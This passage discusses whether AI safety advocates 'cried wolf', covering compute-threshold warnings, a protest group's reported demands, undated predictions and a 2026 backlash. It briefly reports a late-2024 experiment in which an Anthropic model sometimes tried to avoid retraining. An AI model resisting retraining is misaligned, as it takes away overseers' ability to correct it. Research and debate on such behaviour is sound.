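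Other examples are stronger. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a policy group, said that models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. By then Meta had already publicly released Llama 2, which was above the lower figure, without any such disaster. The report's claim was conditional, so it wasn't a failed prediction, but the threshold was much too low. The protest group StopAI reportedly went further, demanding the deletion of every model above 10²³ operations because any of them might cause extinction, and later removed the demand from its website. The sympathetic writer couldn't confirm this but thought that, if true, it would be the clearest case of crying wolf.

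Advocates have also cut context from quotations, as Schneider's critics did. In late 2024, researchers reported that one of Anthropic's models sometimes tried to avoid retraining in an experiment designed to test for this. A popular account that posts warnings about AI presented the result as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. One of the researchers complained that the post implied the model had tried to escape in the real world. A reader found that the post had quoted the researcher almost word for word but left out that it was an experiment. He thought this was fair because any short summary loses context. Another reader compared it to drugging a man until he turned violent and then reporting only that he had attacked someone. The second reader was right, because people needed the missing context to judge how worried to be.

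Warnings without dates are harder to trust because they can't be shown to have missed a deadline. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects the catastrophe. He may be right that nobody can know, and a conditional claim like "if anyone builds this, everyone dies" can be true without a date. But the public still has some reason to trust him less than someone who might be proved wrong. The writer who searched for failed predictions accepted this point and set a limit for her own side. She thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035.

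In 2023 a researcher who shared the advocates' concern had described how this might happen sooner. He thought their campaign might have been "too successful too soon", because leading scientists and politicians had staked their reputations on a danger that was probably more than ten years away. In his scenario, AI would have done some harm by 2028 but caused nothing near a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly, and leaders might be even harder to convince just as the real danger began. He wanted advocates to say openly that the dangerous systems might well be decades off. In the replies, one reader expected AI to keep improving so visibly that few would think the warnings foolish. Another expected people to enjoy the benefits and accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful.

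So far the first reader has been closer to the truth, since public alarm was far greater in September 2026 than in 2023. The backlash still came, while alarm was at its height. Its leading critics accused advocates more of running a coordinated campaign than of making failed predictions, and President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Advocates who had followed the 2023 advice to stress how uncertain the timing was could have answered a charge of crying wolf, but not the charge of running a coordinated campaign.
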